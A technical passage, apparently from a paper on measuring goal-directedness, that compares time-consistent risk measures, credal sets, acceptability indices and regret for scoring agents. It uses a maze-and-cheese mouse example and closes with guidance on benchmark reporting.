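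The proof derives two requirements. One is independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom that mixing two distributions with the same third one must not reverse their ranking. CVaR violates this axiom, but backward calculation requires it because the best choice in one branch should not depend on what happens in another. Any continuous functional that satisfies independence ranks distributions by the expected utility of the total.

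Translation requires that adding the same amount to both totals never reverses their ranking, since the best choice should not depend on rewards already collected. Most utility functions fail this requirement. Suppose a mouse's utility is the square root of all the cheese it has eaten. Before eating anything, it prefers a certain 4 grams to a fair gamble between 0 and 10 grams, because the expected utilities are 2 and 1.58. After eating 10 grams, it prefers the gamble, which now has an expected utility of 3.82 against 3.74 for the certain 4 grams. Only linear and exponential utilities avoid such reversals.

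Keeping track of the whole distribution of future rewards in every state doesn't help, because the theorem covers that method too. If rewards are discounted, even exponential utility needs a different risk parameter at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that starts with θ = 0.5 has to use θ = 0.17 ten steps later.

Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer reached a similar conclusion in 2009 without assuming any particular optimisation method. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, restate the theorem and prove that it already holds for two steps. The theorem concerns functionals that are monotone, translation-invariant and time consistent, give a payoff of zero a value of zero, and give a negative value to any payoff that may be negative but is never positive. If the value at the start depends only on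 the probability distribution of the final payoff, and each step offers enough fresh randomness, the functional must belong to the entropic family, which includes the expectation, the worst case and some risk-seeking functionals. Only the expectation and the worst case in this family are coherent, so a coherent functional that satisfies these conditions allows no intermediate degree of caution.

Beiglböck and colleagues argue that this form of law invariance is stronger than it looks because it ignores when the uncertainty is resolved. A bet on the first of two coin tosses has the same distribution as a bet on the second, but the agent learns the result of the first bet earlier. They propose adapted law invariance, which lets the value depend on when information arrives as well as on the distribution. Under this weaker condition and some continuity assumptions, the time-consistent functionals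 are exactly those that reapply a law-invariant risk measure at each step. CVaR is then allowed if the evaluator applies it step by step.

The timing can affect the value considerably. If an evaluator applies the 20% contamination functional at each toss, the four-payoff gamble is worth 4.32 when the first coin separates {0, 10} from {4, 6}, but 4.00 when it separates {0, 4} from {6, 10}, even though the four payoffs are equally likely in both cases.

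*Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) drops a different assumption, translation invariance. It works in continuous time, where an equation determines a payoff's value backwards from the end. With translation invariance, the paper recovers the entropic family. Without it, under some further conditions, the law-invariant functionals take the form Φ⁻¹(E[Φ(X)]), where Φ is an increasing or decreasing function that may also vary over time. The square-root mouse is an example. It values the four-payoff gamble at 3.62 whether it calculates in one step or two. This consistency helps when the entire payoff comes at the end, but if rewards arrive along the way, the mouse still has to remember how much it has eaten.

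Both limiting theorems concern law-invariant functionals, which depend only on a known probability distribution. Lower previsions generally aren't law invariant, as Ellsberg's urn shows, so the theorems don't rule out time-consistent lower previsions with intermediate caution. The theorems are therefore a stronger objection to using CVaR to model risk aversion than to using credal sets to model ambiguity.

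### Applying the functional at every step

The simplest fix is to define the agent's objective step by step. The only change to soft value iteration is that the chosen functional replaces the expectation in E[V(s′)]. The functional then applies to the environment's transitions but not to the agent's own random choices, as with the per-action minimum. The resulting policies are time consistent by construction.

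The drawback is that caution accumulates. Suppose each of ten fair coin tosses pays 1 for heads. The expected total is 5, and the CVaR of the total at level 0.5 is 3.77. Applying the same CVaR at every toss gives 0, because the worse half of each toss is tails. The score can therefore depend on whether an evaluator records the tosses as one step or as ten.

Changing the level doesn't fully solve this. A level of about 0.80 per toss reproduces the value of 3.77 for ten tosses, but for a hundred tosses it gives 37.7, while the CVaR of the total is about 46. They differ because good and bad luck partly cancel over a long sequence, and a step-by-step functional doesn't account for this. The entropic risk measure avoids the discrepancy, but it depends on the unit of utility. A step-by-step functional is easiest to defend when the steps correspond to real events, such as the days on which a system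 receives new information, and the evaluator has estimated the level of caution from choices at that scale.

### Rectangular credal sets

For a lower prevision, time consistency is a property of the credal set. The set for CVaR at 0.5 contains every distribution that gives each of the four payoffs a probability of at most one half. One member gives 0 and 10 a probability of one half each, so the first branch is certain. Another gives 0 and 4 a probability of one half each, so 0 is certain once the first branch has occurred. Combining the former's probabilities for the first coin with the latter's for the second makes 0 certain from the start. The set excludes that combination, so the direct calculation gives 2, while the two-step calculation gives 0.

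Acciaio and Penner call such a combination a pasting. They show that, given the continuity condition, a coherent risk measure is time consistent exactly when its sets of distributions contain all their pastings. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider call a credal set with this property rectangular. The sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets of robust Markov decision processes also have this property, because each state's probabilities vary independently.

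An evaluator can make any credal set rectangular by adding the missing pastings, but this may reduce the lower previsions. The four-payoff gamble's value drops from 2 to 0 for the CVaR set and from 4 to 3.87 for the 20% contamination set.

The change can also alter the meaning of the problem. Suppose the mouse enters the maze on two days, and each day the cheese is on the left with the same unknown probability p, between 0.3 and 0.8. Going left on the first day and right on the second gives an expected total of p + (1 − p) = 1 whatever p is. No plan can guarantee more, because p may be 0.5. Taking the crumb on both days guarantees only 0.8. The rectangular set allows p to be 0.3 on the first day and 0.8 on the second, so going left and then right guarantees only 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

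Without the rectangular set, the plan is time inconsistent. A single day's result doesn't rule out any value of p, so on the second day going right has a lower prevision of 0.2, which is less than the crumb's value of 0.4. A mouse that reconsiders will take the crumb. Its expected total at p = 0.3 is then 0.7, less than it could have guaranteed by taking the crumb on both days.

The table gives scores for four behaviours, using only positive values of β. The maximum is 2 log 3, or 2.20 nats. The per-policy scores are the same whether p is constant or can change between days, because in both cases the comparison policies go left and right equally often each day. These calculations and the earlier ones for a single decision are new.

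| Behaviour | Score, expected utility at p = 0.55 | Score, per-action minimum | Score, per-policy minimum | Guaranteed total if p can change | Guaranteed total if p is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 0.28 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Left, then crumb | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Left both days | 2.20 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Crumb both days | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

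Under the per-policy minimum, going left and then right scores the same as going left twice. Only the guaranteed totals for a constant p show that going left and then right is a perfect hedge. The mouse that abandons its hedge gets almost no credit under expected utility and none under the per-policy minimum, although it maximised a lower prevision on both days.

Rectangular sets are the easiest to use with soft value iteration. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, developed the necessary algorithm, partly for inferring goals from experts who are unsure of their environment. They point out that the usual methods assume the expert knows the transition probabilities, and so can mistake the expert's caution for part of the goal.

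If the probabilities for different actions vary independently, the update becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + min over q of E_q[V(s′)]

where q ranges over the admissible transition probabilities for that state and action. This is the per-action minimum, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. If the actions in a state share their uncertainty, the algorithm instead finds the single q for that state that minimises Σ exp(β·Q(s, a)). This is the many-step version of the per-policy minimum. The minimisation is convex if the set is, and takes polynomial time, though Mai and Jaillet could not reduce it to the fast bisection search that works for separate actions.

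*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) avoids searching for the worst probabilities in ordinary robust planning with certain sets of this kind by using a penalty instead. The penalty depends on the policy when actions share their uncertainty. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) notes that each round of robust value iteration multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor. Mai and Jaillet prove the same for the soft version. With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than a hundredth of its initial size.

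Mai and Jaillet's objective differs slightly from MEG's. Its worst-case transition minimises the sum of future utility and future entropy, so a state can count as bad because it offers few choices. If two next states lead to the same utility, but one offers three equally good actions and the other only one, the worst-case transition favours the state with one action. An evaluator who wants a guarantee on utility alone would need to compute that guarantee separately for the resulting policy.

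### Remembering the running total

To keep the CVaR of the total reward as the objective, an evaluator can add the reward collected so far to the state. This method, which Bäuerle and Ott described in 2011, avoids the error that Hau and colleagues found. It uses the identity

CVaR at level a = max over z of { z − E[max(z − X, 0)]/a }

For any fixed target z, the expression in braces is an expected utility with a penalty for falling short of z. For the four-payoff gamble at level 0.5, a target of 5 gives an average shortfall of (5 + 1)/4 = 1.5. The value is then 5 − 1.5/0.5 = 2, which is the correct CVaR. In Hau and colleagues' example, a target of 10 gives a value of 0 for the certain option and −14 for the gamble.

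The same identity works for MEG, although no published paper appears to have used it this way. For each positive β and each target z, the evaluator runs ordinary soft value iteration with the shortfall penalty as the final utility, then keeps the target with the highest total of utility and entropy. The policy and the target can be optimised in either order because both maximise the same expression. However, a random mixture of two policies can have a lower CVaR than either policy, so increasing β may skip some levels of competence that a complete comparison set would include.

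The amount of computation depends on how many different reward totals are possible. In a grid of 40 squares with rewards of 10, −1 or −10 per move, 20 moves can produce 230 different totals, so 40 states become up to 9,200. If rewards can take any value, the evaluator has to round them. The method also assumes that the agent knows its running total, and an evaluator should check that it does before marking it down for ignoring the total.

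### Carrying forward the branches that did not happen

An agent whose credal set isn't rectangular can also stay consistent by changing how it updates on evidence. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind the agent of Aryal and colleagues, represents each hypothesis by a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and values a return f at λ·E_μ[f] + b. After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of μ that fits the observation and adds to b the expected return from the branches the observation ruled out.

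Suppose the mouse plans to go left on the first day and right on the second, and finds cheese on the first day. If p is 0.3, it had a 0.7 chance of finding none, and going right would then have earned 0.7 on average. The offset is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If p is 0.8, the offset is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The mouse now compares its options for the second day, counting the cheese it has already found:

| Second-day choice | Value at p = 0.3 | Value at p = 0.8 | Minimum |
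|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.3 × 1.3 + 0.49 = 0.88 | 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.04 = 1.48 | 0.88 |
| Right | 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.49 = 1.00 | 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.04 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crumb | 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.49 = 0.91 | 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.04 = 1.16 | 0.91 |

Going right is still best, even if the mouse found nothing on the first day. Intermediate values of p don't change either result. The agent then rescales the values so that a return of 0 is worth 0 and a return of 1 is worth 1, which leaves their order unchanged. With a single hypothesis, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. The update is linear, so the software only has to track the extreme points of the set and never creates new ones.

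The drawback is that the best action depends on what the agent would have received in situations that never occurred. Two mice with the same evidence and options may therefore act differently and both be right. To score such an agent, an evaluator needs its plan for the unobserved branches, which a record of behaviour doesn't contain. Aryal and colleagues' software also covers only problems in which the state doesn't change, so it can't yet be used to score an agent that moves through an environment.

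Soft value iteration can't use this update directly, because the value of a state now depends on the plan for other branches. An evaluator can avoid the difficulty by computing the comparison policies from the start of the sequence. This is another new derivation. For a fixed policy, expected utility plus 1/β times the entropy is linear in the distribution over environments. In suitable coordinates it is also concave in the policy, so for a convex credal set the maximum and minimum can be exchanged:

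max over π of min over P of { E[X] + H(π)/β } = min over P of V_P(start)

The evaluator runs ordinary soft value iteration under a given P, then searches the credal set for the P that gives the lowest starting value. In the two-day maze, this P sets p to 0.5 on both days for every positive β. As in Mai and Jaillet's method, the worst case covers entropy as well as utility. The search may take a lot of computation if P is a mixture of several environments, because an optimal agent then has to remember past observations to learn which environment it is in.

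This method suits an agent that commits to a plan or updates in the infra-Bayesian way, while Mai and Jaillet's method suits an agent that treats the uncertainty at each step as new. The mouse's behaviour on the second day can help an evaluator choose between them. If the mouse goes left on the first day and right on the second, and repeats this in other mazes with a constant p, it is probably hedging across days. If it keeps switching to the crumb, it is probably reconsidering, and an evaluator using a score that assumes commitment would mistake its change of mind for a lack of interest in cheese.

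## Combining and comparing scores across environments

Most systems face more than one environment, and a regulator or buyer often wants a single figure for all of them. The best-known way to combine results is universal intelligence, a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they give a policy π the score

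Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess has a small weight and it fails at nearly everything else.

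Universal intelligence measures success, which is not quite the same as pursuing a goal. Legg and Hutter describe a complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It adds the same amount to every agent's Υ, whereas MEG would be zero there. K is also uncomputable, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. But ordinary benchmarks combine results in much the same way, as a weighted sum of averages over tasks, so it matters how replacing each average with a lower prevision changes the sum.

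The weights are also uncertain because K depends on the programming language, or "reference machine". Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, but the weights depend exponentially on K, so a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, for any environment, there is a machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Υ as one member of a family of measures, each with its own non-negative weights, and calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

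### When the whole is worth more than the tasks

The hedge that worked across two days also works across tasks. Suppose a laboratory hides cheese in two mazes and uses the same unknown chance p, between 0.3 and 0.8, of putting it on the left. If each maze is scored separately, a mouse that goes left in both has a lower prevision of 0.3 in each, and a mouse that goes left in the first and right in the second has 0.3 and 0.2. But the second mouse's expected total is 1 whatever p is, while the first mouse's could be as low as 0.6.

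This is an example of superadditivity across tasks. An evaluator who adds the separate lower previsions treats p as if it could differ between the mazes, and so gives the hedging mouse 0.5 and ranks the two mice in the wrong order.

The weights affect how well tasks hedge each other. With weights of 1/2 and 1/4, which Υ would give to environments of one and two bits, the second mouse's total is 0.25 + 0.25p. Its minimum is 0.325, compared with 0.20 for the weighted sum of the separate minima. Most of the hedge is lost because the second maze has too little weight to offset a low score in the first.

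The two calculations agree when the evaluator specifies a separate credal set for each environment and allows every combination of their members, as a rectangular set does for successive steps. This agreement does not depend on whether the runs are statistically independent. In the two mazes, the laboratory may draw the cheese's position independently each time, but the chance p is the same in both. Similarly, if twenty driving simulators share one doubtful estimate of tyre grip, the evaluator should take the minimum once, over the possible values of grip. If the simulators have unrelated errors, adding the minima is correct.

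With separate sets, we can easily define a cautious version of Υ by replacing V with a lower prevision in each environment. The value in each environment can also be a Choquet integral, as it is for universal agents with incomplete predictions.

The parts also add up when one distribution is the worst for every task, as it is for the mouse that goes left twice. For a Choquet integral, it is enough that the payoffs are comonotonic. Under contamination, the value depends only on the mean and the worst outcome, so two payoffs add up whenever they share a worst outcome, even if they move in opposite directions elsewhere. Neither condition is enough for general credal sets.

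When the separate task scores don't sum to the total, the evaluator can't say how much each task contributed. In the two mazes, going right adds 0.2 to the total if counted first and 0.7 if counted second. Averaging over both orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory, assigns 0.55 to going left and 0.45 to going right. This divides the credit fairly, but the shares change whenever the evaluator adds or removes a task. A developer who uses them to decide which task to work on therefore gets an answer that depends on all the other tasks in the suite.

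CVaR has the same difficulty when an evaluator pools runs from several tasks. Suppose half the runs come from a task where the agent scores 0, 4, 6 or 10 with equal probability, and half from a task where it always scores 5. The pooled CVaR at level 0.5 is 3.5. Löhr and colleagues show how to split such a quantity by task. Once the threshold that separates the worse half of the runs from the rest is fixed, here at 5, each task contributes only its average shortfall below that threshold. The first task accounts for the whole deduction of 1.5 from the threshold. But if the agent always scored 3 on the second task, the threshold would fall to 3 and the first task's deduction would drop to 0.75, although the agent's behaviour on the first task had not changed.

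### Rankings with gaps

Scoring each option with a single number ranks every pair of options, including pairs that the evidence can't separate. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several criteria that leave such pairs unranked. Each criterion excludes some options and keeps the rest.

- Interval dominance excludes an option if another option's lower prevision is higher than its upper prevision.
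- Maximality excludes an option if some other option is better under every distribution in the credal set.
- E-admissibility excludes an option unless at least one distribution in the set makes it the best available.

The mouse has three fixed actions, and p ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. Going left has the interval 0.3 to 0.8, going right has 0.2 to 0.7, and the crumb has 0.4. Interval dominance excludes nothing, because no action's upper prevision is below another's lower prevision. Maximality also excludes nothing, because no action beats another at every p in the range. Going left beats the crumb only if p is above 0.4, going right beats the crumb only if p is below 0.6, and going left beats going right only if p is above 0.5. E-admissibility does exclude the crumb, because no value of p makes it the best action.

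| Range of p | Interval dominance excludes | Maximality excludes | E-admissibility excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | Nothing | Nothing | Crumb |
| 0.45 to 0.65 | Crumb | Crumb | Crumb |
| 0.55 to 0.8 | Right and crumb | Right and crumb | Right and crumb |

So E-admissibility excludes the action that lower prevision ranks first. Troffaes gives a similar example, in which a coin's chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Of six bets, the one with the highest lower prevision pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. This bet is maximal but not E-admissible. Randomising between two of the other bets, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, guarantees an expected 2.4. If the options include all such mixtures, maximality and E-admissibility coincide. In the maze, tossing a coin to choose between left and right guarantees an expected 0.5, so all three criteria exclude the crumb if that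 option is included.

The choice of criterion depends on who faces the ambiguity. If only the evaluator is in doubt about p, E-admissibility is the right test. But a mouse that is itself in doubt about p and can't randomise may reasonably take the crumb, and maximality permits that choice.

E-admissibility oddly rejects the crumb only when left and right are both available. If left were the only alternative, the crumb would survive because it would be best for p below 0.4. It would also survive if right were the only alternative. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) traces this to the definition, which selects a set of options directly instead of building it from comparisons of pairs. An evaluator who uses the criterion to compare competing agents should therefore list all of them.

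Interval dominance takes the least computation of the three criteria, but it loses information when the agents' expected utilities depend on the same unknown. Suppose one agent's expected utility is p and another's is p − 0.05, where p ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. The first agent is better at every p, but the intervals, 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.25 to 0.75, overlap almost completely, so a reader who sees only the intervals cannot rank the agents. Ranking them requires comparing their expected utilities under each distribution. By Troffaes's count, twenty options need 40 lower or upper previsions for interval dominance and 380 for maximality. He suggests using interval dominance to eliminate the weakest options before applying either of the other criteria.

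As the credal set shrinks, all three criteria exclude at least as many candidates as before. Ranking by lower prevision, by contrast, usually produces a single winner even if the evaluator knows nothing about the probabilities, so a published ranking based on it can look decisive only because of the method.

The same criteria apply when the environment weights are uncertain. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 and 0.3 in two environments, another scores 0.6 and 0.5, and the evaluator can defend any weight from 0.5 to 0.8 on the first environment. The first agent has the higher weighted average whenever that weight is above 0.4, so maximality ranks it higher without an exact weight.

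Filling the remaining gaps by majority vote can produce cycles. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat evaluation criteria as voters that rank language models. On the formal logic questions of the MMLU benchmark, a majority vote of accuracy, speed and brevity ranks GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks removes the cycles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others, which happened in 44 subjects.

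Majority voting still gives a consistent ranking when criteria disagree, provided the models can be lined up so that, under each criterion, they rank lower the further they are from one best position in either direction. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria that Gordienko and colleagues examined. Maximality always avoids cycles because it requires unanimity, but it leaves some pairs unranked. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) ranks classifiers over many data sets and several criteria, and also deliberately leaves two of them incomparable if the evidence is too weak to separate them.

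### How much doubt an agent can withstand

Even with two agents and one environment, the ranking can depend on the size of the credal set. Agent A has an average utility of 0.8 and a worst case of 0. Agent B has an average of 0.7 and a worst case of 0.5. Under ε-contamination, A is worth 0.8(1 − ε) and B is worth 0.7 − 0.2ε.

| Contamination ε | 0 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
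| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Agent B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The agents' scores cross at ε = 1/6, so an evaluator who published only the scores at ε = 0.1 would recommend A, and one who published only those at ε = 0.25 would recommend B. Either choice could be defensible, since the data rarely determine ε that closely.

The evaluator can fix a benchmark b and report the largest ε at which the agent still reaches it, instead of fixing ε and reporting the value. For an agent with mean m and worst case w, where b lies between them, this largest ε is (m − b)/(m − w). With a benchmark of 0.6, A tolerates a contamination of 0.25 and B tolerates 0.5.

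Finance has a general theory of such figures. Cherny and Madan (2009), in *New Measures for Performance Evaluation*, call them indices of acceptability and relate them to the amount of stress a cash flow can tolerate. In reward form, with X for the utility minus the benchmark, the index is

α(X) = the largest x for which L_x(X) ≥ 0

where L_x is a lower prevision whose credal set grows with x. (Strictly, α is a supremum, and it is zero if no positive x qualifies.) Kováčová, Rudloff and Cialenco (2020), in *Acceptability Maximization*, list the four axioms:

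- Monotonicity: a payoff that is never lower has an index at least as high.
- Scale invariance: multiplying X by a positive number doesn't change the index.
- Quasi-concavity: if two payoffs both reach level x, so does any weighted average of them.
- The Fatou property: if a bounded sequence of payoffs all reach level x and converge to a limit, the limit reaches x too.

Cherny and Madan proved that the indices with no upper limit that satisfy these axioms are exactly those that come from a growing family of coherent functionals. Contamination meets the no-upper-limit condition when its level is written as x = ε/(1 − ε). The index is then (m − b)/(b − w), the average surplus over the benchmark divided by the worst shortfall below it, which is 1/3 for A and 1 for B.

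The index is easy to compute because L_x(X) can only fall as x rises. The evaluator doubles or halves a trial level until the index lies between two levels, then repeatedly bisects the gap. Ten bisections reduce the gap to about a thousandth of its original width. Kováčová and colleagues use the same method to find the highest index that any available option can reach, which an evaluator could use as a benchmark for an agent's robustness. Over several steps, though, the plan with the highest index at the start usually does not remain the best.

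Other families of functionals give other indices. In one family that Eberlein and Madan (2009) describe in *Maximally Acceptable Portfolios*, a payoff reaches level x if the worst of 1 + x independent draws is positive on average. The gamble that pays 0, 4, 6 or 10 averages 3 for the worse of two draws, so with a benchmark of 3 its index is 1. This family never gives a loss more than 1 + x times its original weight, which they consider too little for disasters. They prefer a family that can increase the weight of the largest losses without limit. All of their examples are law invariant, so an evaluator facing ambiguity would do better with a family of increasingly large credal sets that reflects which probabilities are in doubt.

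An acceptability index replaces the choice of ε with the choice of a benchmark. If the benchmark is 0.7 instead of 0.6, A tolerates a contamination of 0.125 and B tolerates none, so the order reverses. The order switches at a benchmark of 2/3, the value at which the two agents' scores cross. Choosing a benchmark still seems better than choosing ε, because users often know what performance they need, while hardly anyone knows what share of the probability to distrust.

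The index also misses some differences that matter. It gives zero to every agent whose average is below the benchmark, whether the average is 0.59 or 0.1. An agent that always gets 0.61 tolerates any amount of contamination, so it ranks above an agent that averages 0.9 and never gets less than 0.59, though few people would choose the first agent. This happens because the index is scale-invariant. *Dynamic quasi-concave performance measures* (2012) explains that a scale-invariant measure depends on the direction of a position but not its size. Eberlein and Madan state that an acceptability index is not a preference ordering.

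Pitera and Rásonyi (2023), in *Utility-based acceptability indices*, drop scale invariance. Their index is the highest degree of risk aversion at which the payoff is still acceptable. With exponential utility, this is the largest θ for which the entropic value reaches the benchmark. Suppose A gets 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, and B gets 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0.5. With a benchmark of 0.6, A's index is about 1.9 and B's is about 4.4. Doubling the utilities and the benchmark halves both indices, so the index depends on the size of the stakes. Like the entropic functional, it needs a meaningful unit of utility.

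Quasi-concavity is also questionable. Suppose several evaluators each have their own family of credal sets, and a policy gets the highest level that any of them would grant. If two policies get their levels from different evaluators, a blend of the two may satisfy neither evaluator. *Star-shaped acceptability indexes* (2021) covers such cases by representing each of its indices as the maximum of a family of quasi-concave ones. In *Ranking Metrics*, Hitaj, Mastrogiacomo and colleagues (2026) require only that a blend of a payoff and a guaranteed amount never ranks below both. They also found that different metrics of this kind can order the same portfolios very differently, so the choice of index is itself a substantial decision.

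The natural summary of an agent's indices across several environments is the smallest one, because it is the largest ε at which the agent still meets every benchmark. If B's index is 0.5 in one environment and 0.2 in another, its overall index is 0.2. Unlike an average, this summary doesn't let success in one environment make up for failure in another. It also gives no credit for hedging across environments, so it suits requirements that the agent has to meet everywhere.

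### Stakes and ambiguity that differ between environments

An evaluator has to put values on a common scale before adding or averaging them. Legg and Hutter do this by capping the total reward in each environment at 1. The cap keeps the sum finite, but it doesn't make environments equally informative. Every agent scores close to the maximum in an environment whose total reward can vary only between 0.99 and 1, and an environment whose total varies between 0 and 0.01 hardly affects the overall score.

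A common remedy is to rescale each environment so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. Coherent functionals allow this rescaling, but ambiguity can produce strange results, as in the maze example.

| Functional | Value of random policy | Value of best policy | Left, rescaled | Right, rescaled | Crumb, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at p = 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
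| Per-action minimum | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Per-policy minimum | 0.47 | 0.50 | −5 | −8 | −2 |

The last row comes from dividing by a gap of only 0.03 between the random and the best policy. The random policy already hedges, so the best policy can hardly improve on it, and dividing by such a small gap makes ordinary differences between actions very large. In an average over ten environments, this one maze could outweigh the other nine. An evaluator should not rescale this way when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

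MEG is bounded between zero and log n nats per decision, where n is the number of available actions. But a total in nats favours environments with many decisions. Ten choices between two actions can score up to 6.9 nats, while one such choice can score only 0.69. The evaluator must also decide whether to fit β separately in each environment, which measures how purposeful the agent is in each, or to fit one β to all of them, which tests whether it is equally purposeful throughout. With separate fits, a mouse that approaches visible cheese 80% of the time in one maze and always in another scores 0.19 and 0.69, or 0.89 in total (summed before rounding). If the same β must describe both mazes, the total is only 0.74, because no single level of competence fits both.

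Differences in ambiguity are harder to remove than differences in stakes. With a likelihood region, going left had a lower prevision of 0.34 after 20 days of records and 0.48 after 200, so two identical mice would get different values only because researchers had studied one maze for longer. This is appropriate for a buyer deciding where to rely on a system, since the guarantee is weaker in the less familiar maze. But it would mislead an evaluator comparing the mice, who should test both in the same mazes with the same credal sets.

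### Worst-case value or worst-case regret

If the credal set includes a distribution under which every policy earns nothing, all lower previsions drop to zero and the score doesn't distinguish between policies. Regret avoids this by comparing a policy with the best policy for each distribution. The regret under a distribution is the best policy's expected utility minus the policy's own, and worst-case regret is the largest such difference over the credal set. Where every policy earns nothing, this difference is zero, so including such a distribution doesn't change the worst-case regret.

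| Policy | Lower prevision | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.30 | 0.40, at p = 0.3 |
| Always right | 0.20 | 0.60, at p = 0.8 |
| Always the crumb | 0.40 | 0.40, at p = 0.8 |
| Fair coin between left and right | 0.50 | 0.30, at p = 0.8 |
| Left with probability 0.6, otherwise right | 0.46 | 0.24, at both ends |

By worst-case regret, always going left is as good as always taking the crumb, because each could miss out on 0.4. The best policy is now a coin that leans towards the left, where p allows the larger gain, instead of a fair coin. If each action's value in MEG is minus its worst-case regret, always going left and always taking the crumb both score 0.41 nats. (This version of MEG is new.) Under the per-action minimum, they scored 0 and 1.10 respectively. By the regret measure, the two mice are therefore equally plausible seekers of cheese, which seems a fair reading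 of either choice.

But regret, like averaged ranks, depends on which other options exist. Suppose p lies between 0.3 and 0.75. The crumb has a worst-case regret of 0.35 and going left has 0.40, so the crumb is better. If someone blocks the tunnel on the right, the worst-case regret of going left falls to 0.10, because the crumb is now the mouse's only alternative. The crumb's stays at 0.35, so going left is now better, although neither action has changed. The lower prevision of a fixed action doesn't depend on which other options are available.

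Worst-case value is better when a shortfall is harmful in absolute terms, as in driving, and when agents come from fields with different options. Worst-case regret is better for judging whether an agent made good use of its opportunities, which is closer to what most people mean by pursuing a goal. When the two disagree, publishing both takes little extra work because both measures use the same expected utilities.

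### What others need in order to compare

Suppose a laboratory publishes an index of 0.5 for agent B. To compare this with its own result, a second laboratory needs to know the benchmark, the average (0.7), the worst case (0.5) and the outcomes over which the first laboratory took the worst case. It also needs to know which family of credal sets the first laboratory used and why. It can then recompute B's value at any ε, or B's index for any benchmark between 0.5 and 0.7.

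The number of runs belongs in the report as well, because the index can magnify small errors. If B's average has a standard error of 0.02, its index could easily be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.55, even with the worst case known exactly. A's range would be only 0.23 to 0.27. B's index is less certain because B's average and worst case are both close to the benchmark.

A report on a suite of environments should give each environment's weight and value, and specify which unknowns the environments share. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a total of 0.5 for the hedging mouse is the true minimum or a sum of minima that can't occur together. Anyone who uses regret, rescaled values or E-admissibility also has to list the alternatives. For MEG, the report should state whether the minimum applies to actions or to policies, and whether one β covers all environments. Where possible, the laboratory should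 publish each agent's expected utility under each extreme distribution. Readers can then recalculate the lower previsions of fixed policies and check maximality between two of them, but to calculate regret they also need the best policy's value.

A benchmark that publishes more detailed results may need a larger test set if developers use those results to improve their systems. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks on which users may choose any weighting of several criteria, so different models can be best for different users. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needed to keep the best scores accurate grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is of the order of that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For 10,000 submissions,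 ignoring constants, the logarithm gives about 9 and the square root gives 100.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random programs that sent each prompt to one of two models, then used the feedback to combine the programs by majority vote. When the benchmark revealed a submission's task scores whenever no earlier submission had beaten it on every task, the attacker's final program came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials. When the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall average, this happened in 49% of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. An evaluator who publishes incomplete rankings should still hold back some environments and report how often developers have already seen results from the rest.

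## Scoring universal agents whose predictions are incomplete

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights as it observes more. It takes the actions with the highest expected reward under this weighted mixture. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI, like the intelligence score, is incomputable, so it serves only as a theoretical ideal. AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than one, so its "expected reward" has more than one possible meaning.

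### Where the missing probability comes from

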